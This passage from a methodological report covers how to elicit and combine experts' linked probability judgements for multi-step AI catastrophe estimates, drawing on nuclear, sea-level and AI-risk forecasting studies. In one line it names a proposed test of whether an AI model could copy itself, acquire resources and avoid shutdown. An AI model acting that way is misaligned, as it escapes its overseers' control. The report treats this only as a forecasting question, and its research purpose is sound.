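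**Missing answers.** A person may leave a step blank because they have no opinion, think an earlier step is impossible, or, like Soares, reject the way the analyst has divided the argument. Analysts should ask for the reason and collect an overall estimate from everyone. Filling a blank with the column's average weakens the link that the table is meant to preserve, because a value exactly at the average adds nothing to the covariance. If Kokotajlo had left step 5 blank in the reviewers' table, filling it with the other nine people's average of 47% would have cut his product from 43.5% to 21.6%, and the group's whole-row mean from 10.6% to 8.4%.

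### What the main protocols do with a person's answers

Several published protocols describe how to recruit experts, question them and combine their answers. They were designed mainly to estimate quantities, such as a river's flow or a drug's effect, and they differ in how they handle each person's set of answers.

In the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed, each expert gives a range for every quantity, usually as a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Some questions are test questions, called seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. If an expert's ranges are accurate, about one true value in ten should fall outside them. The analyst scores each expert on how well the true values fit the ranges and how narrow the ranges are, and weights experts by the combined score. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

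Giving each person a single weight doesn't preserve the links between their answers if the analyst applies it to one question at a time. Of the two forecasters from the start of the report, A gave 90% on both steps and B gave 10% on both. If A has four times B's weight, the weighted average of their own products is 65%. The weighted average for each step is 74%, and 74% times 74% is 55%, so averaging the steps separately still lowers the result by ten points.

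Researchers also have a heated debate about whether the weights are worth using, and opponents argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure (Hanea 2018). For a chain about AI, it is also hard to find test questions close enough to the real ones. An expert can know a lot about what computer chips will cost at the end of next year but nothing useful about whether humanity could recover from losing control of AI.

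SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, relies on a facilitator instead. The experts write down their judgements privately, see one another's, and discuss why they differ. Then they agree on one distribution, meant to describe what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, count SHELF among the few such tools in active development.

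The final SHELF answer can't mix different people's numbers, because the group gives only one set. If the group judges each step assuming the earlier ones hold, multiplying its answers is as legitimate as multiplying one person's. But a sharp disagreement disappears into a compromise. If A and B settled on 50% for both steps, they would get 25%, the same as mixing gives, and no calculation on the final answer could reveal that they had disagreed. They would do better to agree on a probability that A's picture is right. A forceful member may also pull the group towards one view, so the published record should include the private judgements.

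In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert answers privately, sees the others' answers without names, discusses them, and answers privately again. For a probability, the questions usually ask for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then the best guess, so that people consider both extremes first. The analyst averages the second answers. Each expert has answered every step, so the analyst can keep the links between those answers by multiplying each expert's answers together before averaging across experts. Averaging the answers to each step first loses the links.

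In the second round, a forecaster who changes their mind about step 3 after the discussion may leave their answers to steps 4 to 6 unchanged, even though they gave those answers assuming that step 3 would come true for reasons they no longer find convincing. Anyone who revises a step should be shown the later ones again.

### Asking about dependence itself

A table with one row per forecaster shows how answers vary together across people. To learn how one person's uncertainties are linked, as Dana's were, the analyst has to ask that person. Researchers have tried several forms of question, mostly on pairs of ordinary quantities. For each form, the table below gives the answer that would mean no link and the answer that corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, assuming the two quantities follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

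| Question about quantities A and B | No link | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the correlation? | 0 | 0.5 |
| How strong is the link, from 1 (very strong, negative) to 7 (very strong, positive)? | 4 | 5.5 |
| A is at its 70th percentile. At which percentile do you expect B? | 50th | 60th |
| Of two random cases, one has the higher A. What is the chance that it also has the higher B? | 50% | 67% |
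| A is above its median. What is the chance that B is too? | 50% | 67% |
| What is the chance that both are above their medians? | 25% | 33% |

The answer to the percentile question is a conditional quantile, which should be closer to the 50th percentile than the percentile given in the question, unless the link is perfect. In an example in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999), an expert who is told that a man's height is at the 70th percentile and expects his weight to be at the 60th has implied a correlation of 0.5. The answer to the question about two random cases is a concordance probability, the chance that the case with the higher value of one quantity also has the higher value of the other. This question is natural for people or companies, because there are many of them, but awkward for a one-off event. An expert on the extinction of a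 single frog species would have to imagine two separate worlds with a population in each, and a forecaster of AI risk would also have to imagine two worlds.

Clemen and Reilly tested three of these questions in November 1997 on 58 business students, all of whom had met the idea of correlation before. The students saw the distribution of each of several monthly financial returns, but no plot of one against another, and judged three pairs of returns.

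| Pair of returns | True correlation | Asked directly | Concordance | Conditional quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Chrysler and a car-industry index | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Chrysler and Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| One student's average error | | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The students put the pairs in the right order but understated the strong links. Their error was almost the same whichever question they were asked, though they found the direct question easiest. The average error of about 0.24 is large, since answering 0.74 every time would have given an average error of 0.26. But the averages across all 58 students miss the truth by only 0.10 to 0.13, so much of the individual error cancels out.

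*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports a larger project, in which two experiments compared the six methods in the first table. The participants included MBA students with some statistical training, and the pairs of quantities included height and weight as well as shares and share indices. Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate method. People also found it easier than the other methods, varied less in their answers, and never gave a mathematically impossible result. The seven-point scale also did well. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied correlations that cannot exist. Conditional probabilities came fourth of the six for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency.

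That last result is a concern for anyone who builds chains, since a chain consists of conditional probabilities. The experiment tested only whether such answers could be turned into a correct correlation, so it doesn't show how far off people are on the steps of a risk argument. It is still a reason to train respondents on an example with a known answer before they start. Training in a method improved performance somewhat in these experiments, as did familiarity with the quantities.

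Later studies with experts did not settle which question works best. Morales Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2013) split 14 experts into two groups and asked them about air pollution in Alabama, using two versions of a model linking sulphur dioxide emissions to fine particles. The three most accurate experts had all given correlations directly. But when the researchers averaged over both versions of the model, the experts who answered conditional questions did better. The versions differed in ways that might explain this, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

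There is more agreement about the value of asking several people. Averaging several methods helped each judge in the 2000 experiments, but *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) found that adding experts generally improved correlation estimates much more than adding methods. An analyst with a limited budget should therefore ask more people one simple question.

In a more demanding test on 4 July 2022, Rongen and colleagues asked their seven experts to estimate how peak flows on ten tributaries of the river Meuse vary together. Ten rivers make 45 pairs, and answers given pair by pair can contradict one another. For example, if the first river always rises with the second, and the second with the third, the first and third can't be unrelated. So each expert drew a network of arrows between the rivers and gave a strength for each arrow. Software then worked out the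 remaining correlations and blocked impossible ones.

The researchers compared the results with 106 past floods on nine of the rivers. All seven experts came close to the observed correlations, and the combined judgement did about as well as the best of them. Changing the experts' weights hardly affected the combined judgement until the researchers added an expert who performed badly. This is the most encouraging result in the literature, but the experts were specialists judging rivers that share the same rain, and nobody can score a forecaster's estimate of the correlation between two steps of an AI catastrophe.

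Experts who are good at giving ranges for single quantities aren't necessarily good at judging how quantities depend on each other. In a rainfall study by Morales Nápoles and colleagues (2016), the experts who scored best on single quantities were not the ones who scored best on dependence. An analyst who uses the classical model should therefore be wary of applying its weights to questions about dependence.

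How accurate the answers need to be depends on the model. Clemen and Reilly used the example of an invented airline deciding whether to buy an aircraft, with four uncertain quantities, including the ticket price and the hours flown. With correlations included, the expected profit was $12,417 and its standard deviation $20,206. Treating the quantities as independent left the expected profit almost unchanged but raised the standard deviation to $23,628. They then moved each of the four nonzero correlations up or down by 0.25, roughly the students' typical error. In half of the 76 workable combinations, the expected profit stayed within 7% of the original and the standard deviation within 13%. In this example, rough answers about dependence were good enough, and better than assuming independence. When they allowed any possible set of correlations, the expected profit ranged from about $6,600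 to $22,000.

Forecasters can describe the link between two answers with a word instead of a number. Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants use a method called THERP, in which an assessor picks a level of dependence between two mistakes and a formula converts it into a probability. If P is the usual chance of the second mistake, its chance after the first one is (1 + K·P)/(K + 1), where K is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium, 1 for high and 0 for complete. For two mistakes that each have a 1% chance, the chance of both is 0.01% if they are independent, 0.06% with low dependence, 0.15% with medium, 0.5% with high and 1% with complete dependence. The choice of level can change the result a hundredfold, so assessors need to agree on what words like "medium" mean.

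### The nuclear accident studies

In the 1990s the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran joint expert panels on what happens after a reactor accident. Both had computer programs that modelled how released radioactive material moves through the air, onto the ground, into food and into people's bodies. The programs needed hundreds of input values, and the panels had to estimate how uncertain those values were.

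The organisers ran into a problem that also affects AI surveys. The numbers in a model may mean nothing to the people who know the subject. Experts refused to give ranges for the coefficients that govern transfers from one part of the environment to another, but they were willing to judge things that somebody could in principle measure. For example, a plume of contaminated air spreads sideways as it travels, and a standard formula gives its width at distance x as A·xᴮ. Hardly anyone has an opinion about A and B, but an expert on the atmosphere can give a range for the plume's width 1 or 10 kilometres downwind.

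The analyst then looks for a joint distribution of A and B that reproduces the experts' ranges for the widths. Researchers call this probabilistic inversion. Usually many joint distributions fit, so the analyst needs a further rule, such as choosing the one that adds the least information beyond the experts' answers.

Ignoring the link between the coefficients can greatly exaggerate an expert's uncertainty, as an invented example shows. Suppose an expert is unsure of a plume's width by a factor of 1.6 either way at 1 kilometre, and by the same factor at 10 kilometres, with no link between the two errors. With distances in metres, these answers imply a correlation of −0.99 between B and the logarithm of A, because a plume that starts out narrower has to spread faster to reach the same width. An analyst who kept the range for each coefficient but drew the two independently would get an uncertainty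 at 10 kilometres of a factor of about 35 either way, instead of the expert's 1.6.

The panels recorded links between quantities with the question about medians, which asks how likely one quantity is to be above its median if another turns out to be above its own. Werner and colleagues note that the experts became familiar with this format, and take it as a sign of how much training matters. Students did poorly on this type of question in 2000, so the nuclear panels' use of it is some evidence that people can learn it. However, the panels could not check most of the answers, so the experts may have become comfortable with the question without answering it accurately.

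An analyst working on a chain about AI should likewise ask about things that people can picture. Asking "What is the chance of permanent disempowerment, given high-impact failures?" is more like asking for a model's coefficient than for a plume's width. The analyst could instead ask how quickly a government could switch off a widely used system, or how many warning incidents would come first, and work back from the answers. Some of those answers could be checked within a few years.

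### Ice sheets and the size of the tail

Forecasts of sea-level rise involve a sum instead of a product. Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica each contribute to the rise, and planners want a high-end figure for the total, often the 95th percentile, which the total has a 5% chance of exceeding. Links between the errors do not change the mean of the sum, but they change its extremes a great deal.

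Suppose the three contributions have normal distributions with the same spread. The total's 95th percentile then lies 1.7 times as far above its median as a single sheet's does if the contributions are independent, 2.4 times as far if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and three times as far if they are perfectly correlated. Adding the three sheets' 95th percentiles is therefore correct only if the contributions are perfectly correlated, and otherwise makes the total too high.

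The dispute began with an elicitation by Bamber and Aspinall (2013), which used the classical model and put the 95th percentile of the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 at 84 centimetres. De Vries and van de Wal (2015) reanalysed the same answers and objected that this single figure hid strong disagreement among the experts. Their own method showed how far the experts agreed. It gave a high-end figure of 53 centimetres, with the middle half of the range of expert opinion running from 38 to 77. They also found that the 84-centimetre figure was sensitive to assumptions the experts had not been asked about, such as the shape of the distributions. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke replied, defending their approach and criticising the alternative.

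The same answers produced high-end figures 31 centimetres apart, depending on how the analysts combined them. A planner who wants the chance of a very high sea needs one distribution that includes the pessimists' views in proportion to their weight, while a reader who wants a typical expert's view of the high end should look at the experts one by one. Analysts could not have learned from either calculation how the experts thought the ice sheets were linked unless someone had asked them.

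Bamber and colleagues (2019) did model those links in a new study. They asked 22 experts about snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea for each ice sheet, and again weighted the experts by their answers to test questions. They modelled the correlations between these processes, both within one ice sheet and between sheets, and the tendency of extreme values to occur together, which statisticians call tail dependence. They estimated that if the world warmed by 5°C, the ice sheets would add a median of 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a 95th percentile of 178. For 2°C, the figures were 26 and 81.

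Including the correlations and tail dependence raised the estimates by roughly 15%. Without them, the 178 centimetres would be about 155, and a difference of 23 centimetres matters to anyone building a sea wall. The increase is still smaller than the gap between combining methods in the earlier dispute, and much smaller than the effect of mixing in Bates's survey, where the whole-row mean was 79% above the mixed one. Links between answers affect the product of six uncertain probabilities far more than they affect the sum of a few contributions.

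### Linked answers in current work on AI risk

Newer projects on AI risk borrow heavily from these protocols. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a method developed mainly on cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage from a successful attempt. They use the IDEA protocol to ask experts for a best guess and a range for each factor, then fit distributions to the answers and combine samples from all the experts and factors in a Monte Carlo simulation.

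That procedure collects much of what a linked table needs. None of the method's six stages is specifically for asking about dependence, so the links between one expert's answers are kept only if each run of the simulation uses a single expert's answers. The team also explores using language models as extra estimators, after checking them against people. An analyst who puts each question to a model in a fresh session gets separate columns, as if different people had answered, but can avoid this by asking for the whole chain in one session and saving it as one row.

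Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They point out that simpler risk models often treat variables as independent or only weakly linked. They compare the scenario method with one based on Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which quantities depend on which, and warn that it is hard to get well-calibrated numbers for such a network from experts.

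Neither publication includes a table of each forecaster's answers. Murray and colleagues put their detailed results in a companion paper, and Jackson and colleagues set out questions for the field without modelling a particular threat. Carlsmith's tables, which have a row for each reviewer and each superforecaster, are therefore more useful for studying dependence than either of these newer and more elaborate efforts. Readers cannot run the shuffle test on a survey that reports only a median for each question, however large its panel.

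Poor records are common outside AI too. Werner and colleagues found 53 case studies in which analysts asked experts about dependence, in fields such as ecology, infrastructure and energy. About 37% of the write-ups omitted how the analysts had combined the experts' answers, and about a third left the number of experts unclear. It would take an AI panel little effort to publish the anonymous rows of answers, the exact wording of each question and the rule for handling blank answers, and others could then try different ways of combining the answers.

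## Keeping each forecaster's answers together, or mixing them on purpose

An analyst who has every forecaster's complete answers may still want to mix them. Whether that is a mistake depends on why one person's answers to different steps are related. In the earlier invented example, forecaster A answered 90% to both steps and forecaster B answered 10% to both.

If A and B have rival pictures of how the world works, and each is equally likely to be right, the risk is either 81% or 1%, and the best estimate is the whole-row figure of 41%. The same table of answers could also arise if each step really has a 50% chance, but A is a pessimist who adds 40 points to every answer and B is an optimist who subtracts 40. The true risk is then 25%, which is what mixing gives, and whole-row combination is 16 points too high.

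So the link between a person's answers may carry information about the world, or it may be one error that the person repeats at every step. An analyst who can't tell which can assign a probability to each. If the analyst gives a 70% chance that the link is informative, the estimate is 25% plus 0.7 × 16 points, or about 36%.

### What the extra combinations are worth

Mixing also produces many more results. If ten people each answer six steps, keeping each person's answers together gives ten results, while mixing them gives a million. A chart of the million looks much more solid than a chart of the ten, though both come from the same 60 numbers.

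Mixing does reduce noise when people's answers to different steps are unrelated. Suppose each column's standard deviation is half its average. With ten respondents, the standard error of the whole-row mean is about 53% of the true figure, and mixing cuts it to 40%. Matching that precision with whole rows would take about 18 respondents. With 42 respondents, mixing cuts the standard error from 26% to 19%.

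The smaller standard error from mixing is useful for a small panel, but losing a real link between each forecaster's answers can easily outweigh it. Carlsmith's ten reviewers had a whole-row mean of 10.6%, with a standard error of 4.6 points. Their mixed figure was 5.6%, with a standard error of about 3 points. If the link between their answers is informative, mixing biases the estimate down by about 5 points, so its typical error is about 5.8 points (the square root of 3² + 5²), against 4.6 for whole rows. This comparison is rough because the 5-point gap comes from the same ten people. If the link is a shared error, mixing reduces both the bias and the standard error.

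### When mixing is defensible

The strongest reason to mix different forecasters' answers is a belief that each forecaster's errors are correlated across the steps. Sandberg defended mixing for the Drake equation on this ground. In a survey, some people may give high numbers at every step simply because they prefer high numbers.

An analyst can check for this by adding a few unrelated questions, such as the chance of a severe pandemic in the next ten years. If the people who give high answers on the chain also give high answers to these, part of the link between each person's answers is probably due to temperament. Adjusting each person's answers for that tendency may then be better than mixing, because mixing removes the whole link, including any informative part.

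Sometimes no single source has estimated every factor, so there are no complete sets of answers to keep together. In an engineering study, for example, one laboratory may have measured how often pipes break and another how often pumps fail. The obvious method is then to draw each factor from its own literature. The analyst is still assuming that the sources' errors are independent, which is doubtful if they used the same instruments or data.

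An analyst may also want each step answered by the people who know most about it. Chip engineers might estimate whether powerful AI becomes affordable, and security specialists whether anyone could contain it. Mixing answers on purpose like this can work better than asking everyone every question, but the later experts have to imagine the earlier steps coming true for the reasons the earlier experts gave. If the chip engineers expect such systems only from a huge government project, and the security specialists picture a small company, their two numbers apply to different futures. The analyst can avoid this by showing the later experts the earlier ones' reasoning.

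When forecasters have answered every step, the main argument for keeping each person's answers together is that the meaning of a conditional answer depends on whether that person expected the earlier steps to happen or would be astonished if they did. Only the person's other answers show which.

### What a composite world stands for

A composite world can be read as the view of someone who agrees with A about the first step and with B about the second. Such a person may exist, and if answers to different steps are unrelated in the wider population, mixing is a fair way to guess what other people would have said.

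Bates read the composite worlds as possible states of affairs, each with its own level of risk, and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk one. That is a much bigger claim, because each person's answer already averages over the possibilities that person has in mind, so the answers are not a list of values the true risk might have.

Two respondents, Emil and Farah, might both put a risk at 50%. Emil is sure that it is like the toss of a fair coin, and that nothing anyone could learn would change this. Farah thinks the risk is either 1% or 99%, and can't say which. Their survey answers are identical and so have no spread, although Farah is certain that the world is either very safe or very dangerous.

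A simulation can also turn forecasters' errors into apparent differences between worlds. Suppose two careless people guess a fair coin's chance of landing heads, and one says 30% while the other says 70%. If the simulation treats each guess as a possible world, half of its worlds will have a low chance of heads, even though the coin's actual chance is 50%.

Bates's claim that the risk is more likely than not under 3% means that more than half of the random combinations of answers had a product under 3%. Treating it as a claim about the world requires two assumptions. The first is that each step's true probability is one of the numbers somebody wrote down, with every respondent equally likely to be right. The second is that being right about one step doesn't make a person more likely to be right about the next. Keeping each respondent's answers together removes the need for the second assumption,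 but not the first. Even if both hold, the claim may not hold for another group. Four of Carlsmith's ten reviewers gave answers whose product was under 3%, so by that count the risk is slightly less likely than not to be under 3%.

A better way to find out is to ask people directly how likely it is that well-informed people will put this risk under 3% once the evidence is in. Emil would say 0%, Farah would say 50%, and an analyst who trusts them equally would say 25%. These answers are about possible worlds, or at least about what people could learn about them.

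Each forecaster's answers also have to fit their own overall estimate. Someone whose overall estimate is 17% can give at most about an 86% chance that the true risk is 3% or less. With any higher chance, their overall estimate would fall below 17%, even if catastrophe were certain in all other cases. So a forecaster can consistently believe that we probably live in a low-risk world and that the overall risk is 17%, and evidence for the first belief is no reason to abandon the second.

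Which of the two matters depends on the decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a safeguard costing 20 would halve its probability. Emil and Farah both expect to lose 50 without the safeguard and 45 with it, including its price, so both should buy it today. Now suppose a study could reveal the true risk before they have to decide. Emil would learn nothing from it. Farah would skip the safeguard if the risk were 1%, with an expected loss of 1, and buy it if the risk were 99%, with an expected loss of 69.5. The study would lower her expected loss from 45 to about 35, so it is worth almost 10 to her.

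Bates advised funders to spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and to prepare a strategy for each. This advice is good if most respondents are like Farah but useless if they are like Emil, and the survey's single numbers don't show which they are like. If the spread comes from people who disagree, the research Bates recommended is valuable only if it could show who is right.

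### Averaging the premises or the conclusion

Philosophers have studied the same choice for groups that vote. *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) compares two procedures for answering a question that depends on several others. Members can vote on each premise and derive the conclusion from the majority answers, or vote on the conclusion itself.

Voting on the premises and voting directly on the conclusion can give very different results. Suppose a conclusion is true exactly when two premises are both true, and both are. Each of 101 members judges each premise correctly 70% of the time. The majority will almost certainly be right about both premises, so a vote on the premises will lead to the right conclusion. But each member has only a 49% chance (70% × 70%) of being right about both, and anyone who gets either wrong will vote against the conclusion. A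 direct vote is therefore right only about 42% of the time.

Bovens and Rabinowicz found that voting on the premises is always better if the group wants to be right for the right reasons. If the group cares only about the final answer, voting on the premises is still usually better, but voting on the conclusion sometimes is.

The example assumes that each member's mistakes about the two premises are unrelated. If 70% of members are right about both and 30% are wrong about both, then 70% vote for the conclusion and voting on premises has no advantage. Voting also ignores how confident each person is, unlike averaging probabilities. The result is therefore a reason to collect answers to the separate steps, but a weak argument for mixing them.

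*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling Generalized. Part Two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) drops a requirement common in earlier theories of pooling probabilities, that the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Instead, the group can treat some events as basic, pool opinions on those, and derive the rest. If A and B treat each of their two steps as basic and agree that the steps are independent, the group gets 50% for each step and 25% for both. If they treat "both steps happen" as basic, it gets 41% for that event, the average of their 81% and 1%.

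Both procedures are coherent, and mathematics can't determine which events should be basic, so it is sensible to choose the ones people have evidence about. An engineer who has tested valves but never a whole reactor knows more about the premises than about the conclusion. Someone whose view of AI comes from a general picture of how technology changes societies may have little separate evidence about each step.

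Robert Laddaga pointed out a related result in 1977 that has since looked like a flaw in averaging. Even if everyone in a group agrees that two events are independent, the average of their opinions can make the events dependent.

For example, two engineers agree that two pumps fail independently. One gives each pump a 20% chance of failure, so the chance that both fail is 4%. The other gives each pump 2%, so the chance that both fail is 0.04%. The averages are 11% for each pump and 2.02% for both, but if the pumps were independent at 11% each, the chance that both fail would be 1.21%. The averages therefore imply that one pump's failure raises the other's chance of failure from 11% to about 18%, which neither engineer believes.

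This is sensible if the engineers disagree about something that affects both pumps, such as the quality of the oil. The pumps are independent once the failure rate is known, but the group doesn't know the rate. If one pump breaks, that is evidence for the engineer who expected breakages, so the group should raise its probability that the other will break too. If instead the true rate is 11% and the engineers only err in opposite directions, one pump breaking is no evidence about the other, and the group should say 1.21%. The puzzle about independence and the choice between rows and columns therefore both depend on whether people disagree about a shared fact or only have different habits of answering.

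### Do people's answers hang together for good reasons?

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*) recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. In an earlier tournament, the sceptics had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The organisers expected the worried participants to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%.

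The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe moved from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's moved from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. Small movements are common in adversarial collaborations like this one. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scientists who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration reported that beliefs had shifted.

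Several findings suggest that each participant's answers were linked by their view of the world. For example, the sceptics' median probability that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% for the worried group. The sceptics would have answered lower if they had leaned towards safety on every question.

The groups disagreed about what happens next: how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their starting points help explain why they disagreed on all of these questions at once. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less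 intelligent ones. Either assumption pushes a forecaster's answers to several later steps in the same direction, so if the assumption is wrong, the error affects all of those answers.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, offers similar evidence. It sorts the speakers' premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals, and traces the dispute over existential risk to a few causal premises. A belief of that kind would affect several steps of a risk argument at once.

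There is also evidence for shared error. In the earlier tournament, AI specialists' median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, against 0.38% for superforecasters. The experts also gave higher figures than the superforecasters for extinction from nuclear and biological weapons, though the gap was widest for AI, so some of their pessimism may be general. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They suggest that people look for evidence that suits them when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The data also fit a sincere belief that AI will develop much as others expect for some years and then become dangerous quickly.

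People may also take their answers from one another. One of the most informative questions for each group in the collaboration was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the question was informative mostly because a change of mind among trusted people would signal new evidence. Still, if ten respondents all defer to the same two writers, their ten rows contain far fewer than ten independent opinions, and keeping each row whole doesn't correct that.

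The worried group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe as a difference in worldview. A reader of the institute's summary objected that this description fits only if the group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. If the group trusts them only about AI, that may be special pleading. Nobody has tested this, although the institute lists a similar test among its ideas for future research.

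The project can't show how strongly answers are linked among forecasters in general, because its organisers chose people from the two extremes, which exaggerates any correlation. The average final forecast of all 22 participants, about 12%, reflects the decision to invite equal numbers from each side. The institute also says it does not know how its forecasting questions were correlated with one another, and lists how to ask about this as an open problem.

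The results bear on Bates's advice to look for evidence about which world we live in. Participants helped generate about 250 ideas for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If two people's disagreement is a guide to the possible worlds, the evidence that arrives by 2030 will do little to show which one we live in.

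Conditional forecasts like these also show a danger of mixing that is hard to see in a plain chain. To explain how informative a good question was, Rosenberg and colleagues use two made-up participants and an event with a 20% chance. The first participant puts the overall risk at 25%, falling to 6.2% if the event happens and rising to 29.7% if it doesn't. The second puts it at 1%, rising to 3.37% if the event happens and falling to 0.41% if it doesn't. Each person's two conditional figures, weighted by the event's 20% chance, must average to their overall figure, and they do. But combining the first person's 25% with the second person's conditional figures gives an impossible forecast, because no average of 3.37% and 0.41% comes to 25%. In a plain chain, any combination of probabilities is arithmetically possible, so you can't detect a combination that makes no sense by calculation.

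### Does splitting a question help?

All of this assumes that the step answers are worth having, but experiments on splitting questions give mixed results. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) had 280 people make 1,078 estimates for ten problems, some directly and some by estimating parts and multiplying them. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made estimates worse on other problems. *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) asked people for probability distributions over quantities and found that splitting improved neither their accuracy nor how well their stated confidence matched their results.

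People in the 1994 experiments estimated quantities with known answers and did not have to imagine a series of unlikely events. The results may therefore not apply to a catastrophe that has never happened, even though it sounds like the extreme and uncertain kind of problem for which chains helped.

Splitting an estimate into parts helps because errors in different parts can cancel. If someone guesses one factor at double its true value and another at half, the product is right, but if they double both, the product is four times too high. So splitting is least useful to people whose errors tend to go in the same direction, and these are also the people whose answers an analyst might want to mix with other people's.

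### Drawing one expert at a time

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) shows what keeping each forecaster's answers together involves in practice. It uses a method from the nonprofit SaferAI to model nine scenarios. Each model multiplies several factors, some probabilities and others quantities, to get an expected yearly loss.

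The experts answer under the IDEA protocol and also state how confident they are that the truth lies within each range they give. Software turns each set of answers into a distribution, using a beta distribution (a curve confined between 0 and 1) for probabilities and a related curve with a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum for quantities. Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and draws every factor from that expert's distributions.

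The result is a mixture distribution, the average of the experts' distributions. Its mean is the average of the experts' means, so it matches the mean from whole-row combination. Its spread includes both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. If Emil and Farah had answered in this format, Farah's range would have run from 1% to 99%, and the difference between the two forecasters would have been visible.

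Once the score on a benchmark (a standard test of an AI system's abilities) is fixed, the simulation still draws each factor in a run separately from the chosen expert's ranges. Murray and colleagues note that the shared score accounts for some of the dependence between steps, but the simulation leaves out any other reason an expert has for being unsure of several factors at once. For Dana, the invented forecaster who thought alignment was either hard or easy, it would still give 16% instead of the 25% that her view implies.

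The method's drawback is that each expert strongly influences the result. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert therefore supplies a ninth of the runs, so a single person can determine everything above the 89th percentile.

Mixing different experts' answers can change the result a lot. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of two factors, and eight experts give 1 for both while a ninth gives 10 for both.

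| Result of a run | One expert at a time | Mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% of runs | 79% |
| 10 | none | 20% |
| 100 | 11% | 1% |
| Mean | 12 | 4 |

When each expert's answers are kept together, the mean is 12 with a standard error of 11, and leaving out the ninth expert would lower the mean to 1. Mixing the answers gives a steadier figure, but only by assuming that the ninth expert's two high answers are unrelated. If both come from one argument, the accurate summary is that eight experts expect 1 and one expects 100, and the next step is to examine that argument.

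Outliers are more troublesome when they are also confident. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 across the nine experts, but varied from 0.08 to 0.8. An expert with a low correlation can be far from everybody else and still give a narrow range, which adds a narrow peak to the mixture. Every expert has the same weight, so the others' doubts don't shrink that peak.

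The nine experts answered for only one of the nine models, which alone required 50 estimates from each person in each of two rounds. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, answer as each of five imaginary experts, based on a description of each.

On the model that both kinds of panel answered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Each model has three quantities, and these differences compound when the quantities are multiplied. If each is 54% too low, the product is about a tenth of what it should be. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of how much AI would increase the total loss was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

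The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. The more similar the rows are, the less it matters whether they are kept whole or mixed, so the two methods will give nearly the same answer for these five. This agreement is not reassuring, because the five rows came from one model in five roles rather than from separate sources of evidence. Each prompt also dealt with only one factor, so little besides the role description ties a simulated expert's answers together. If the model tends to guess low, that tendency is in all five rows, and neither method of combining them can remove it. For eight of the nine models, there are no human answers to show how large that tendency is.

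## Modelling dependence with copulas, and bounding the result when it is unknown

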